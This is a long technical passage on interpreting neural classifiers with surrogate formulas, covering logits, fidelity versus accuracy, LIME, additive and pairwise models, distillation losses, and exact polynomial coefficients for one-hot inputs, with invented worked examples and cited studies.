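# Explaining neural classifiers with closed-form formulas of their input features

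## Neural classifiers and the formulas that imitate them

A neural classifier is a trained neural network that takes a list of features, such as a person's age and years of schooling, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It computes these probabilities using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which nobody can interpret by reading them. One way to explain the network is to find a short, explicit formula that returns nearly the same probabilities. Readers can then see from the formula whether a feature has any effect, whether that effect levels off, and whether it depends on another feature. The method is easy to get wrong because a formula can predict the correct classes very well and still be a poor description of the network.

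### From features to a probability

Logistic regression is the simplest relative of a neural classifier. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example that estimates the probability that a film review is positive. Its six features include the number of positive words (three in the sample review), the number of negative words (two) and the logarithm of the review's length. Each feature has a weight, such as 2.5 for positive words and −5.0 for negative words. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant to get a total, z, which is 0.833 for the sample review.

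Nothing keeps z between 0 and 1, so it is not yet a probability. The sigmoid function turns it into one:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A large positive z gives a p close to 1, a large negative z gives a p close to 0, and z = 0 gives a p of 0.5. For the sample review, p is 0.70.

The number z is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1. One more positive word, with the other five features unchanged, adds 2.5 to the logit and so multiplies the odds by exp(2.5), about 12, in any review. The change in probability depends on its starting value. Here the probability would rise from 0.70 to 0.97, while for a review already at 0.999 it would hardly change. Effects that add up on the logit scale are compressed on the probability scale, which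 is why many explanatory formulas are formulas for the logit.

With more than two classes, the classifier computes one logit per class. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the softmax probability of each class is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other class's logit.

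### Why reading the weights fails

In logistic regression, the weights can be read directly as an explanation. A neural network's weights cannot be read this way because layers of hidden units sit between the features and the logit. Each unit takes a weighted sum, as in logistic regression, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A large positive weight from "weekly hours" into a hidden unit therefore does not settle whether longer hours raise the final probability. That also depends on the weights leading out of the unit, the outputs of the other units, and where the unit's weighted sum falls on its nonlinear function for that input.

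A network's size makes its weights harder to interpret. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. One of them learned to separate points where x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 from the rest, that is, points outside an ellipse from points inside it. That network has about a million weights for a rule that can be written as one short inequality. The weights also aren't unique, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function.

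*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of stored knowledge sub-symbolic and describes two responses to it. Attribution methods mark the parts of an input that mattered for an output. Interpretable proxies replace the network with a symbolic model, which can also express how features combine.

### Formulas and surrogates

A closed-form formula is an explicit expression built from a finite number of familiar operations on the input features, such as sums, products, powers, exponentials and logarithms. Many networks already meet this definition, since even one with a million weights can be written out as a single expression. To be useful as an explanation, the formula must also be short. How short, and which functions it may contain, depends on the reader. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*,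 would allow Bessel functions for experimental physicists but might keep to plain algebra for doctors. Their example is a formula for cardiovascular risk, x₁x₂(1 − x₂exp(−x₁)), where x₁ is age and x₂ is blood pressure, both rescaled.

A surrogate is a simpler model, here a formula, made to imitate a trained network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts surrogates with pruning, which removes parts of a network but still leaves a network, whereas a surrogate can be a different kind of model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the design goal as a sum of two terms, one for closeness to the network and one for simplicity, with a constant that sets the trade-off between them. The mathematics doesn't determine this constant, so someone has to choose it.

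### The labels, the network and two formulas

Take an invented example with two features, years of education (E) and weekly working hours (H), and the question whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. (The question comes from the Adult dataset, real census records on which researchers try many of these methods.)

The labels are the recorded yes-or-no answers. Two people with the same education and hours can have different labels. The network is trained on these labels. Suppose training gave it a quirk, so that longer hours barely change its output for people with twelve years of education.

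Now one analyst ignores the network and fits a formula to the labels. The result, for the logit, is

z = −2 + 0.4(E − 12) + 0.05(H − 40)

A colleague feeds inputs to the network, writes down the probabilities that come back, and fits a formula to those:

z = −2 + 0.25(E − 12) + 0.03(E − 12)(H − 40)

For four people the numbers look like this.

| Education (years) | Hours per week | Label: over $50,000? | Network | Formula fitted to the labels | Formula fitted to the network |
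|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | no | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 60 | yes | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 40 | no | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 60 | yes | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The person with twelve years of education and a sixty-hour week earns more than $50,000, and the network gets this wrong. The formula fitted to the labels makes a smaller error, but it misrepresents the network. Its hours term implies that twenty extra hours multiply this person's odds by about 2.7, while in the network they have almost no effect. A good surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes, and the formula fitted to the network reproduces this one.

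So only the formula fitted to the network is a candidate explanation of the network. The formula fitted to the dataset describes the dataset, which may be what someone wants, and if they trust it they could use it instead of the network. A formula that closely imitates the network might still depend on different features, especially when the features are correlated, so even the formula fitted to the network may not explain it.

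The same four-way comparison is possible with real data, and an early version used decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions, instead of formulas. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik used 303 heart-disease records and trained a network that classified 84.5% of unseen patients correctly. A standard tree trained on the patients' labels classified 71.0% correctly. Their algorithm, TREPAN, trained a tree on the network's outputs instead. That tree classified 81.8% correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients. It probably did better than the standard tree partly because a tree fitted to labels has fewer records to learn from at each branch, whereas TREPAN can query the network as many times as it needs.

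### Fidelity, and on which inputs

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs, while accuracy is how closely they agree with the labels. Either can be higher than the other. On one of Craven and Shavlik's DNA datasets, the extracted tree matched the labels on 87.6% of cases and the network on only 85.7%, a small gap of about nine cases out of 468.

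Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a gap in the other direction. His networks predict quantities rather than classes, so he measured fidelity with R². This is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between surrogate and network to the variance of the network's output. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means no better than always predicting the network's average output. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reached 0.92. Measured against the true costs, the surrogate scored 0.67, the network 0.87, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs 0.78. The surrogate captured the network's mostly linear behavior but missed the part that made the network more accurate than the directly fitted linear model. This is one small network on one dataset, but it shows that a surrogate can have high fidelity without matching the network's accuracy.

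Comparing probabilities or logits is a stricter test of fidelity than comparing classes. If any probability above one half in the income table counts as a "yes", both formulas agree with the network on all four people, so the formula fitted to the labels gets perfect fidelity despite its wrong hours term.

The "stated set of inputs" is the fitting distribution, the real or artificial inputs on which the surrogate is fitted to match the network. These inputs need not resemble the data. Alaa and van der Schaar define their loss evenly over a cube in which every feature runs from 0 to 1, so one year of schooling with a ninety-hour week would count as much as twelve years with a forty-hour week. TREPAN draws each feature's random values from that feature's own distribution in the training data, which keeps the individual values realistic but can combine them in ways that no record does.

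A fidelity score describes the inputs it was measured on and may not hold for others. Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear surrogate on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and stayed near that level in the highest-income tenth, but fell to 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats exact equivalence, where surrogate and network agree on every possible input, as a separate and more demanding goal whose computational difficulty depends heavily on the kinds of model involved.

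### Global and local formulas

A global formula is meant to hold for all inputs. A local formula is meant to hold only around one decision. In the income example, the formula fitted to the network is global. Around the person with sixteen years of education and sixty hours, it is well approximated by

z = 1.4 + 0.85(E − 16) + 0.12(H − 60)

in which each extra hour adds 0.12 to the logit. Around the person with twelve years and sixty hours, the corresponding local formula gives hours a weight of zero. Both are correct, each in its own neighbourhood. The trouble starts when somebody carries one of them elsewhere: applied to a person with twelve years and forty hours, the formula above returns a probability of 0.01, where the network returns 0.12.

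The best-known local method is LIME, published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016. It generates artificial inputs around the one being explained, collects the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. Because the artificial inputs are random, the explanation can change from run to run, so *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores surrogate models for stability as well as for fidelity on the generated inputs. A later variant, SLIME, allows nonlinear formulas and mixes real neighbouring records with the artificial ones. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) compared the two methods at five points in each of eight datasets and found that SLIME imitated the network more closely.

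Local formulas seem useful when a network's overall behaviour is too complicated for any short expression. But each case needs its own formula, and a hundred of them may not add up to an account of the whole network. Global formulas, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* points out, may smooth away distinct regimes, such as a group of people for whom hours make no difference.

### Where the idea comes from, and three routes to a formula

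The first surrogates were rules and trees. Researchers were extracting if-then rules from networks by 1988, but much of the early work needed special network designs or assumed that each hidden unit acts like an on-off switch. TREPAN, in the mid-1990s, dropped these requirements and treated the network as a black box to be queried. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists the names used for these methods: "pedagogical" for those that use only inputs and outputs, "decompositional" for those that analyze the network's connections, and "eclectic" for those that combine the two. Model distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, came later. Tan and colleagues call their procedure symbolic distillation because it produces an equation.

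Current methods derive a formula in one of three ways. One is to fit the formula to the network's outputs, which comes directly from the pedagogical approach. This requires only the ability to query the network. The analyst can fix the formula's shape in advance or use symbolic regression, an automatic search through mathematical expressions, to find it.

Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs*, compute the formula's coefficients directly from the trained network, without fitting. Their method applies to networks whose features are all categories, each written as a row of zeros with a single one. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, higher powers vanish and the logit is exactly a finite polynomial. Its coefficients come either from derivatives of the logit at an artificial input of all zeros, or from differences between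 the network's logits for that input and for other artificial inputs. The complete polynomial is long and would require the network's output for every possible input, so in practice they keep only the terms that involve one or two features.

The remaining approach matches the network's gradients, the directions in which its output changes fastest. Wetzel uses it because a classifier may base its decision on a simple quantity g but output a complicated distortion of g that no short formula can copy. As long as the distortion can be undone, the gradient of the network's logit lies along the same line as the gradient of g at every input, so a search can look for g without reproducing the distortion.

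## Fitting a formula of fixed shape to the network's outputs

The simplest way to get a formula is to choose its shape beforehand and fit only some numbers or curves to the network's outputs. This fitting is a form of model distillation, which Ba and Caruana (2013) used in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* to make shallow networks imitate deep ones.

### The procedure on four people

Take the invented income network again, with E for years of education and H for weekly hours. The analyst chooses a linear shape for the logit, z = b + w₁(E − 12) + w₂(H − 40), and uses the same four people as inputs. The network returns the probabilities 0.12, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.81, which correspond to logits of −1.99, −1.90, −1.05 and 1.45. The analyst then looks for the b, w₁ and w₂ that minimise a loss, a single number for the total disagreement between formula and network. With the sum of squared differences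 between the logits as the loss, the result is

z = −2.59 + 0.54(E − 12) + 0.065(H − 40)

The last step is to check the fit. Here R² is fairly high at 0.81, but the hours coefficient isn't accurate for anyone. In the network, an extra hour adds about 0.005 to the logit of someone with twelve years of education and about 0.125 to that of someone with sixteen. The formula gives everyone the average effect because its chosen shape doesn't allow the effect of hours to depend on education.

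A real fit needs far more than four inputs, and checking it requires inputs that the fit did not use. These inputs usually come from the training data, with the labels removed. Ba and Caruana warn that a network may have overfitted those records, and that copying a network works best with a much larger set of fresh inputs. For image classification, they added a million unlabelled images to the 50,000 in the training set. They wanted an accurate copy, but their warning also applies to explanations, because a formula fitted only to training records may describe how the network treats cases it has partly memorised.

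### Two losses

The main alternative to squared error on the logits is cross-entropy. If p is the network's probability for an input and q is the formula's, the loss for that input is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q equals p. The two losses differ in how strongly each input pulls on the formula. Write v for the network's logit and z for the formula's. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to z is q − p, while the slope of half the squared error is z − v. Suppose the formula's logit is too high by 1. Where the network's logit is 0, the cross-entropy slope is 0.23. Where it is 6, so that p is already 0.998, the slope is only 0.0016. For squared error the slope is 1 in both places.

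For small errors, cross-entropy behaves like squared error on the logits with each input weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the network's predicted probability. It therefore gives the most weight to inputs with p close to 0.5, and an input at p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99. Squared error weights all inputs equally, and those with extreme logits often dominate it because a simple formula tends to have its largest errors there.

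The choice matters even for the four people. Minimising cross-entropy instead gives

z = −3.06 + 0.59(E − 12) + 0.085(H − 40)

| Education (years) | Hours per week | Network | Linear formula, squared error on logits | Linear formula, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

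The hours coefficient is now about 30% larger, although the network, inputs and formula shape are the same. Cross-entropy gives more weight to the two people with sixteen years of education, whose probabilities are closer to one half, and they are the people for whom hours make a difference.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed that cross-entropy on the probabilities and squared error on the logits are related through a temperature T. All logits are divided by T before the softmax, so a higher T makes the probabilities less extreme. As T grows, the slope of the cross-entropy approaches (z − v)/(NT²), where z and v are the logits of the fitted model and the original network, and N is the number of classes. This is the slope of squared error on the logits, up to a constant, provided that the logits for each input average zero. At lower temperatures,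 logits far below the average hardly affect the fit. This could help, because ordinary training constrains those logits very little and they may be mostly noise, but it could also discard real information about the network.

In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, copies with two hidden layers of at least 300 units gave similar results at any temperature above 8. Copies with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. A short formula is smaller still, so intermediate temperatures seem worth trying. But these experiments counted errors against the labels, so the same temperatures may not give the highest fidelity.

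They also recommend adding a second loss term that rewards the correct labels. This is sensible for a compressed model meant for use, but it is wrong for a formula meant to explain the network, because it pulls the formula away from the network's outputs where the network is mistaken. The softened loss is still used, for example in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), which trains logic networks on the outputs of ordinary neural networks.

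Ba and Caruana prefer fitting the logits to fitting the probabilities. In their example, a network gives three classes the logits 10, 20 and 30, which correspond to probabilities of 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. Cross-entropy depends almost entirely on the last class, while squared error on the logits also penalizes the copy for getting the gap between the other two wrong. They see another advantage in that logits distinguish this case from −10, 0 and 10, which gives identical probabilities. This is a drawback when the goal is to explain the classifier's probabilities, because the formula also has to fit a shift common to all the logits that has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting each input's average logit removes the problem, and with two classes it is enough to fit the difference between the logits.

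Cross-entropy is probably the better choice for explaining what decides borderline cases, while fitting the formula to the logits is better for explaining what separates a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

### The linear formula and the inputs behind it

With squared error, a linear formula needs no iterative search. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, start from the standard least-squares solution:

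β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]

b = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x]

Here x is the list of features, f(x) is the network's output (for a classifier, its logit), β is the list of coefficients, and E is the average over the fitting distribution. Cov[x, f(x)] measures how each feature varies with the network's output, while Cov[x] measures how the features vary with one another and does not depend on the network.

With two features, the first coefficient works out as

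β₁ = (V₂C₁ − S·C₂) / (V₁V₂ − S²)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the features, S is the covariance between them, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariances with the network's output. The second feature appears throughout the formula for the first feature's coefficient. If the network's logit is exactly linear, all of this cancels and β gives the network's own coefficients, whatever the inputs. Otherwise the coefficients describe the network and the fitting distribution together, and a feature that the network ignores can pick up a coefficient from a correlated one.

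The choice of inputs used for fitting can change the coefficients even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose the income network's logit were exactly −2 + 0.25(E − 12) + 0.03(E − 12)(H − 40), and that education (E) and hours (H) varied independently in the fitting distribution. In a linear formula fitted by least squares, the coefficient for hours is then 0.03 times the amount by which average education exceeds twelve years. It is 0.03 for inputs averaging thirteen years of education and 0.12 for inputs averaging sixteen. Both coefficients are correct for their inputs, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell that different inputs would give another.

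### A curve for each feature

An additive formula gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight:

z = b + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Each curve can level off, dip or jump, but a feature's contribution still depends only on that feature's value. Analysts usually build the curves from splines, which are cubic polynomials joined end to end, or from averaged decision trees, which give step functions. Both give explicit but long formulas, and in practice people read the graphs instead. The result is a closed-form formula only in a loose sense until somebody replaces each curve with a short expression.

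Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) ran the standard early experiment in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each on five datasets, then fitted additive formulas to the networks' outputs by minimizing squared error, using logits for the three classification tasks. The table gives their results for the spline version on the classification tasks. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

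| Dataset | Records | Features | Root-mean-square error on the logit | The same error as a factor on the odds | AUC of network | AUC of additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic (telescope events) | 19,000 | 10 | 1.75 | 5.8 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| Pneumonia (patients) | 14,199 | 46 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| FICO (credit applicants) | 9,861 | 24 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 79.4 | 79.5 |

The additive formula closely matches the network on the credit data. On the telescope data, its AUC is only a few points below the network's, but a typical error puts the odds off by a factor of nearly six. AUC is a poor guide to fidelity because it depends only on the ordering of cases and measures agreement with the labels rather than with the network's outputs.

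An alternative, partial dependence, builds each curve by setting one feature to a given value in every record and averaging the network's outputs. The sum of those curves had a logit error of 3.17 on the telescope data, against 1.75 for curves fitted jointly. On the credit data the difference was negligible (0.16 against 0.14).

Tan, Caruana and colleagues also used the credit formula to examine the effect of one feature, the number of months since the applicant's most recent trade. The organisers of the public challenge that supplied the data expected the prediction to fall as this number increased, but the fitted curve rose. The researchers then varied the feature in every record and found that the network's prediction rose for 70% of them. This check takes little computation and tests directly whether the network behaves as the formula suggests.

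Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a curve describes the network or only the data. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a revised version of the study, they used artificial data from a known additive formula. An additive model fitted directly to the data had an error of 0.02, the network had an error of 0.14, and an additive formula fitted to the network had an error of 0.12. An additive model could therefore match the true formula almost perfectly, and the curves fitted to the network differed from that formula because the network's own outputs did.

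The revision also tested what people can learn from formulas of different shapes, using a network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Everyone who saw a linear formula with two features described demand as rising with the hour of the day. Most of them could calculate the predicted increase exactly, but none noticed the rush hours. Of those who saw an additive formula with five curves, 75% described the morning and late-afternoon peaks. The groups were small, with 50 people spread over six kinds of explanation, but the linear result is expected because a straight line cannot show those peaks.

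### Terms for pairs of features

In the bicycle data, rentals peak from seven to nine in the morning and from five to seven in the evening on working days, but around midday on other days. A formula with a separate curve for each feature has only one curve for the hour, which has to average these patterns. A pairwise formula adds terms hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ), each a surface over two features.

Tan, Hooker and colleagues report that adding pairwise terms reduced the surrogate's error on the recorded rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network. On a set of loan records, the error fell from 2.35 to 2.13, compared with the network's 1.91. Pairwise terms made almost no difference on the three classification datasets. This is understandable for the pneumonia and credit data, where the additive formula already ranked cases as well as the network. On the telescope data, the AUC stayed at 90.75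 while the network's was above 94, so the fitted pairs did not capture what the additive formula missed. All these figures measure agreement with the labels, so they are only indirect evidence of the surrogate's fidelity to the network.

If each pairwise term is a product, the least-squares solution still applies. The analyst adds x₁², x₁x₂ and so on to the features and fits a linear formula to the longer list. Belrose and Rigg used such quadratic formulas to approximate networks with one hidden layer trained on images of handwritten digits. The formulas explained over 95% of the variance in the networks' outputs on artificial inputs, which were drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions to imitate the digit images statistically.

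A formula with terms for pairs of features can be long, since the 46 features in the pneumonia data give 1,035 possible pairs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* suggests trying constraints on a simple formula that fits poorly, such as requiring that a curve only rise. It also suggests accompanying a complex formula with readable summaries.

### Curves of weighted sums

An additive index model first forms weighted sums of the features and then applies a curve to each sum:

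z = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁ᵀx) + … + γₖhₖ(βₖᵀx)

In *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018) built this formula as a neural network with a restricted structure, called the xNN. Its first layer computes the weighted sums, a separate small subnetwork learns each curve, and a final layer adds the results. During training, a penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero. An analyst can train an xNN directly on data, or on another network's outputs to use it as a surrogate for that network.

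This shape can express interactions without a special term for them, because

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

which is a sum of two curves, each applied to a weighted sum. In one simulation, Vaughan and colleagues generated data from 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² plus noise. Of the xNN's 20 subnetworks only five remained active, and two of them formed exactly this pair of parabolas for x₃x₄. The mean squared error was 0.0028, close to the 0.0025 that the noise alone would cause.

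An additive index model with enough terms can approximate any continuous function, but the terms may be hard to interpret. On data generated from exp(x₁)·sin(x₂), the xNN again came close to the noise limit by adding a function of −0.43x₁ + 0.33x₂ to a function of 0.46x₁ + 0.34x₂. Few readers would guess the original formula from these two functions. If x₁ were age and x₂ blood pressure, neither weighted sum would be a familiar quantity. Vaughan and colleagues tested the xNN only on simulated data and left its performance as a surrogate for later work.

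### LIME as a weighted fit

All of these fits count every input in the fitting distribution equally. LIME, the local method introduced earlier, weights them by how close they are to the input being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, minimise

Σ exp(−D²/σ²) · (f − g)²

over a set of artificial inputs, where D is an input's distance from the one being explained, f is the network's output and g is the value of a linear formula. The width σ determines how quickly the weights fall off. To keep the formula short, LIME selects a fixed number of features and then finds their coefficients by weighted least squares, so the covariance formula still holds with weighted averages in place of ordinary ones.

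Ribeiro and colleagues fit the class probability rather than the logit, so the coefficients tend to be small wherever the network is nearly certain. Their version for tabular data typically divides each feature into four bins and records only whether an artificial input falls into the same bin as the person whose prediction is being explained. A coefficient for hours therefore compares this person's bin with the other three, rather than measuring the effect of one more hour.

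The method can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The local formulas gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

LIME's weakness is that its explanations depend on the width. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the simplest case, in which the model being explained is itself linear. LIME's average coefficients are then proportional to the model's own, but the factor of proportionality depends on the width and is zero when the weighted centre of the artificial inputs lies exactly in the middle of the person's bin. Inputs inside and outside the bin then have the same average value, so the feature disappears from the explanation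 even if it is important.

For nonlinear models, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that a coefficient can change sign as the width changes, and recommended large widths for that reason. But with a large width, every artificial input has nearly the same weight, so only the choice of bins makes the explanation local.

*ExplainReduce* (2025) starts from many local formulas and reduces them to a small set that approximates the whole model. It tests each formula on its own input and on that input's nearest neighbours, which shows how far from the input the formula stays accurate. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of cases with an acceptable local fit and where the local and global formulas disagree.

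### An exclusive-or defeats the additive formula

Suppose a network takes two yes-or-no features and returns a high probability when exactly one of them is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Network's logit | Best linear or additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |

When all four inputs are equally common, the average logit is 0 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same holds for x₂. Each feature therefore has zero covariance with the output, and least squares sets both coefficients to zero. Fitting a curve for each feature doesn't help, because neither feature has an average effect to fit. The resulting formula gives every input a probability of one half. A reader would conclude that neither feature matters, although changing either one always reverses the network's decision. Adding one pairwise term makes the formula match the network exactly: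 z = −4 + 8x₁ + 8x₂ − 16x₁x₂.

If we remove the input (1, 1) from the fitting distribution, the linear formula −4 + 8x₁ + 8x₂ matches the network perfectly on the remaining three inputs, with an R² of 1. But on (1, 1) it returns a logit of 12, while the network returns −4.

A local fit does better here but still underestimates each feature's effect. Suppose we explain the input (1, 0), giving half weight to each input that differs from it in one feature and quarter weight to the one that differs in both. In the weighted fit to the logits, keeping a feature's value then contributes 2.7, whereas changing that value actually shifts the logit by 8. With equal weights, the contribution is again zero.

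Real networks rarely compute a pure exclusive-or, but milder versions occur. Tan, Caruana and colleagues generated artificial data from an additive formula plus three interactions. One was the product x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. It averaged out to zero, so it did not appear in the fitted curve for x₂. Another interaction, |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, did not average out, and it put a sharp peak into the curve for x₄ that a reader would take for an effect of x₄ alone. Adding the interactions raised the error of the additive surrogates from 0.08 or less to 0.35.

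That rise in error is the method's only sign that a term is missing, and it does not show which one. Adding all pairwise terms does not always fix this, because a pairwise formula cannot represent an exclusive-or of three features.

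## Computing a formula from the network's weights

Fitting treats the network as a black box and uses only its outputs. An analyst who also has the weights can sometimes calculate a formula's coefficients instead of fitting them. In one favourable case, the formula equals the network's logit on every possible record.

### An exact polynomial for categorical features

Zamuner and De Los Rios studied that case, in which every feature is a category in one-hot encoding, a row of zeros with a single one. Higher powers then collapse into first powers, and the logit takes the form

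z = c₀ + Σ cⱼxⱼ + Σ cⱼₖxⱼxₖ + Σ cⱼₖₗxⱼxₖxₗ + …

with a term for every single category, every pair, every triple and so on. The sum stops once the products contain one category from each feature, because a record never has two categories of the same feature.

For a network with one hidden layer, the coefficients follow directly from the weights. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to hidden unit i, bᵢ the constant added in that unit, f its nonlinear function and vᵢ the weight from the unit to the logit. Then

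cⱼ = Σ vᵢ [f(wᵢⱼ + bᵢ) − f(bᵢ)]

cⱼₖ = Σ vᵢ [f(wᵢⱼ + wᵢₖ + bᵢ) − f(wᵢⱼ + bᵢ) − f(wᵢₖ + bᵢ) + f(bᵢ)]

where the sums run over the hidden units and the formula counts each pair once. A single coefficient is the change in the logit when one input switches from 0 to 1 and all the others stay at 0. The pair coefficient uses inclusion and exclusion. It starts from the output with both inputs on, subtracts the two outputs with only one on, and adds back the output with neither on, which the subtraction removed twice. What remains is the part of the joint effect that the two single terms miss. Triples continue the pattern with alternating signs. For deeper networks, the analyst applies the same additions and subtractions to the network's logits for the artificial inputs.

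Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which squares the weighted sum of its inputs. The input weights are 1 and 2, the unit adds no constant, and its output weight is 1. The first input's coefficient is 1² − 0² = 1, the second's is 2² − 0² = 4, and the pair's is 3² − 1² − 2² + 0² = 4.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | Network's logit | x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
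| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

Zamuner and De Los Rios also describe the coefficients as derivatives of the output at the all-zero input, which is true for the collapsed polynomial but generally not for the network itself. In the example, the derivative of the network's logit with respect to x₁ is 0 there, because a square is flat at zero, while the correct coefficient is 1. Differentiating the network would give the coefficients 0, 0 and 4, and so a prediction of 4 instead of 9 when both inputs are on, an error that the differences avoid.

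The result holds even when f is not smooth, although the paper assumes smoothness because it derives the coefficients from a Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of powers. Two inputs have four combinations of 0 and 1, and the formula has four coefficients, so subtraction recovers the coefficients for any function. The same approach works for any number of inputs. The method therefore also covers the ReLU, a widely used function that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a ReLU unit with two input weights of 1 and a constant of −1 computes exactly x₁x₂ on these inputs, because its single coefficients are 0 and its pair coefficient is 1.

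### Digits and proteins

An exact formula with every term is far too long to read, so Zamuner and De Los Rios tested how much of the network's behavior remains when only the short terms are kept. They used images of handwritten digits, reducing each of the 784 pixels to 0 or 1 depending on whether it was brighter than that pixel's average. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 50,000 images, then classified images with the whole network and with two shortened formulas.

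| Classifier | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.948 | 0.914 |
| Formula with single and pair terms | 0.901 | 0.908 |
| Formula with single terms only | 0.705 | 0.725 |

Pairs clearly matter. Removing the longer products seems to lose almost nothing on held-out images, but it loses 4.7 percentage points on the training images. This may be because the longer products carry details the network memorised from particular training images.

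These figures measure accuracy, not the formula's fidelity to the network. Two classifiers that are right on 91.4% and 90.8% of images could agree on as few as 82% of them. Comparing the formula's logits directly with the network's would have measured fidelity.

The terms are fairly easy to interpret as pictures. Zamuner and De Los Rios mapped the strength of the single terms for each digit, and the maps resembled the digits. For the digit zero, the strongest pair terms linked pixels on the ring to pixels in the empty centre. The single terms already highlighted both areas, but only the pair terms could represent that the ring should be filled while the centre is empty.

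Their second experiment used about 58,000 related protein sequences from the RAS family, which helps to control cell growth. For each position in the sequence, a network predicted the amino acid from those at all the other positions. Its 32 hidden units squared their inputs, so every product of three or more inputs had a coefficient of exactly zero, and a formula that stopped at pairs was complete. At most positions, the terms for single inputs predicted nearly as well as the whole network, but at several the pairs improved the prediction considerably. Most of the strongest links between two positions joined amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, which is good evidence that the coefficients reflect real properties of proteins. The experiment is weaker evidence that networks in general can be explained this way, because the researchers chose an activation function that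 guaranteed a short polynomial.

*Inferring High-Order Couplings with Neural Networks* (Decelle, Navas Gómez and Seoane, 2025) describes a related method for extracting interactions among a chosen number of variables, not just pairs, from restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that model how a set of variables occur together.

### Too many terms, and a starting point that no record has

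The number of terms grows quickly. With ten features of eight categories each, the polynomial has 80 single terms, 2,880 pair terms and 61,440 triple terms. The full polynomial has about 3.5 billion terms, but only about 1.1 billion records are possible, so a list of the network's output for every record would be shorter than the exact formula.

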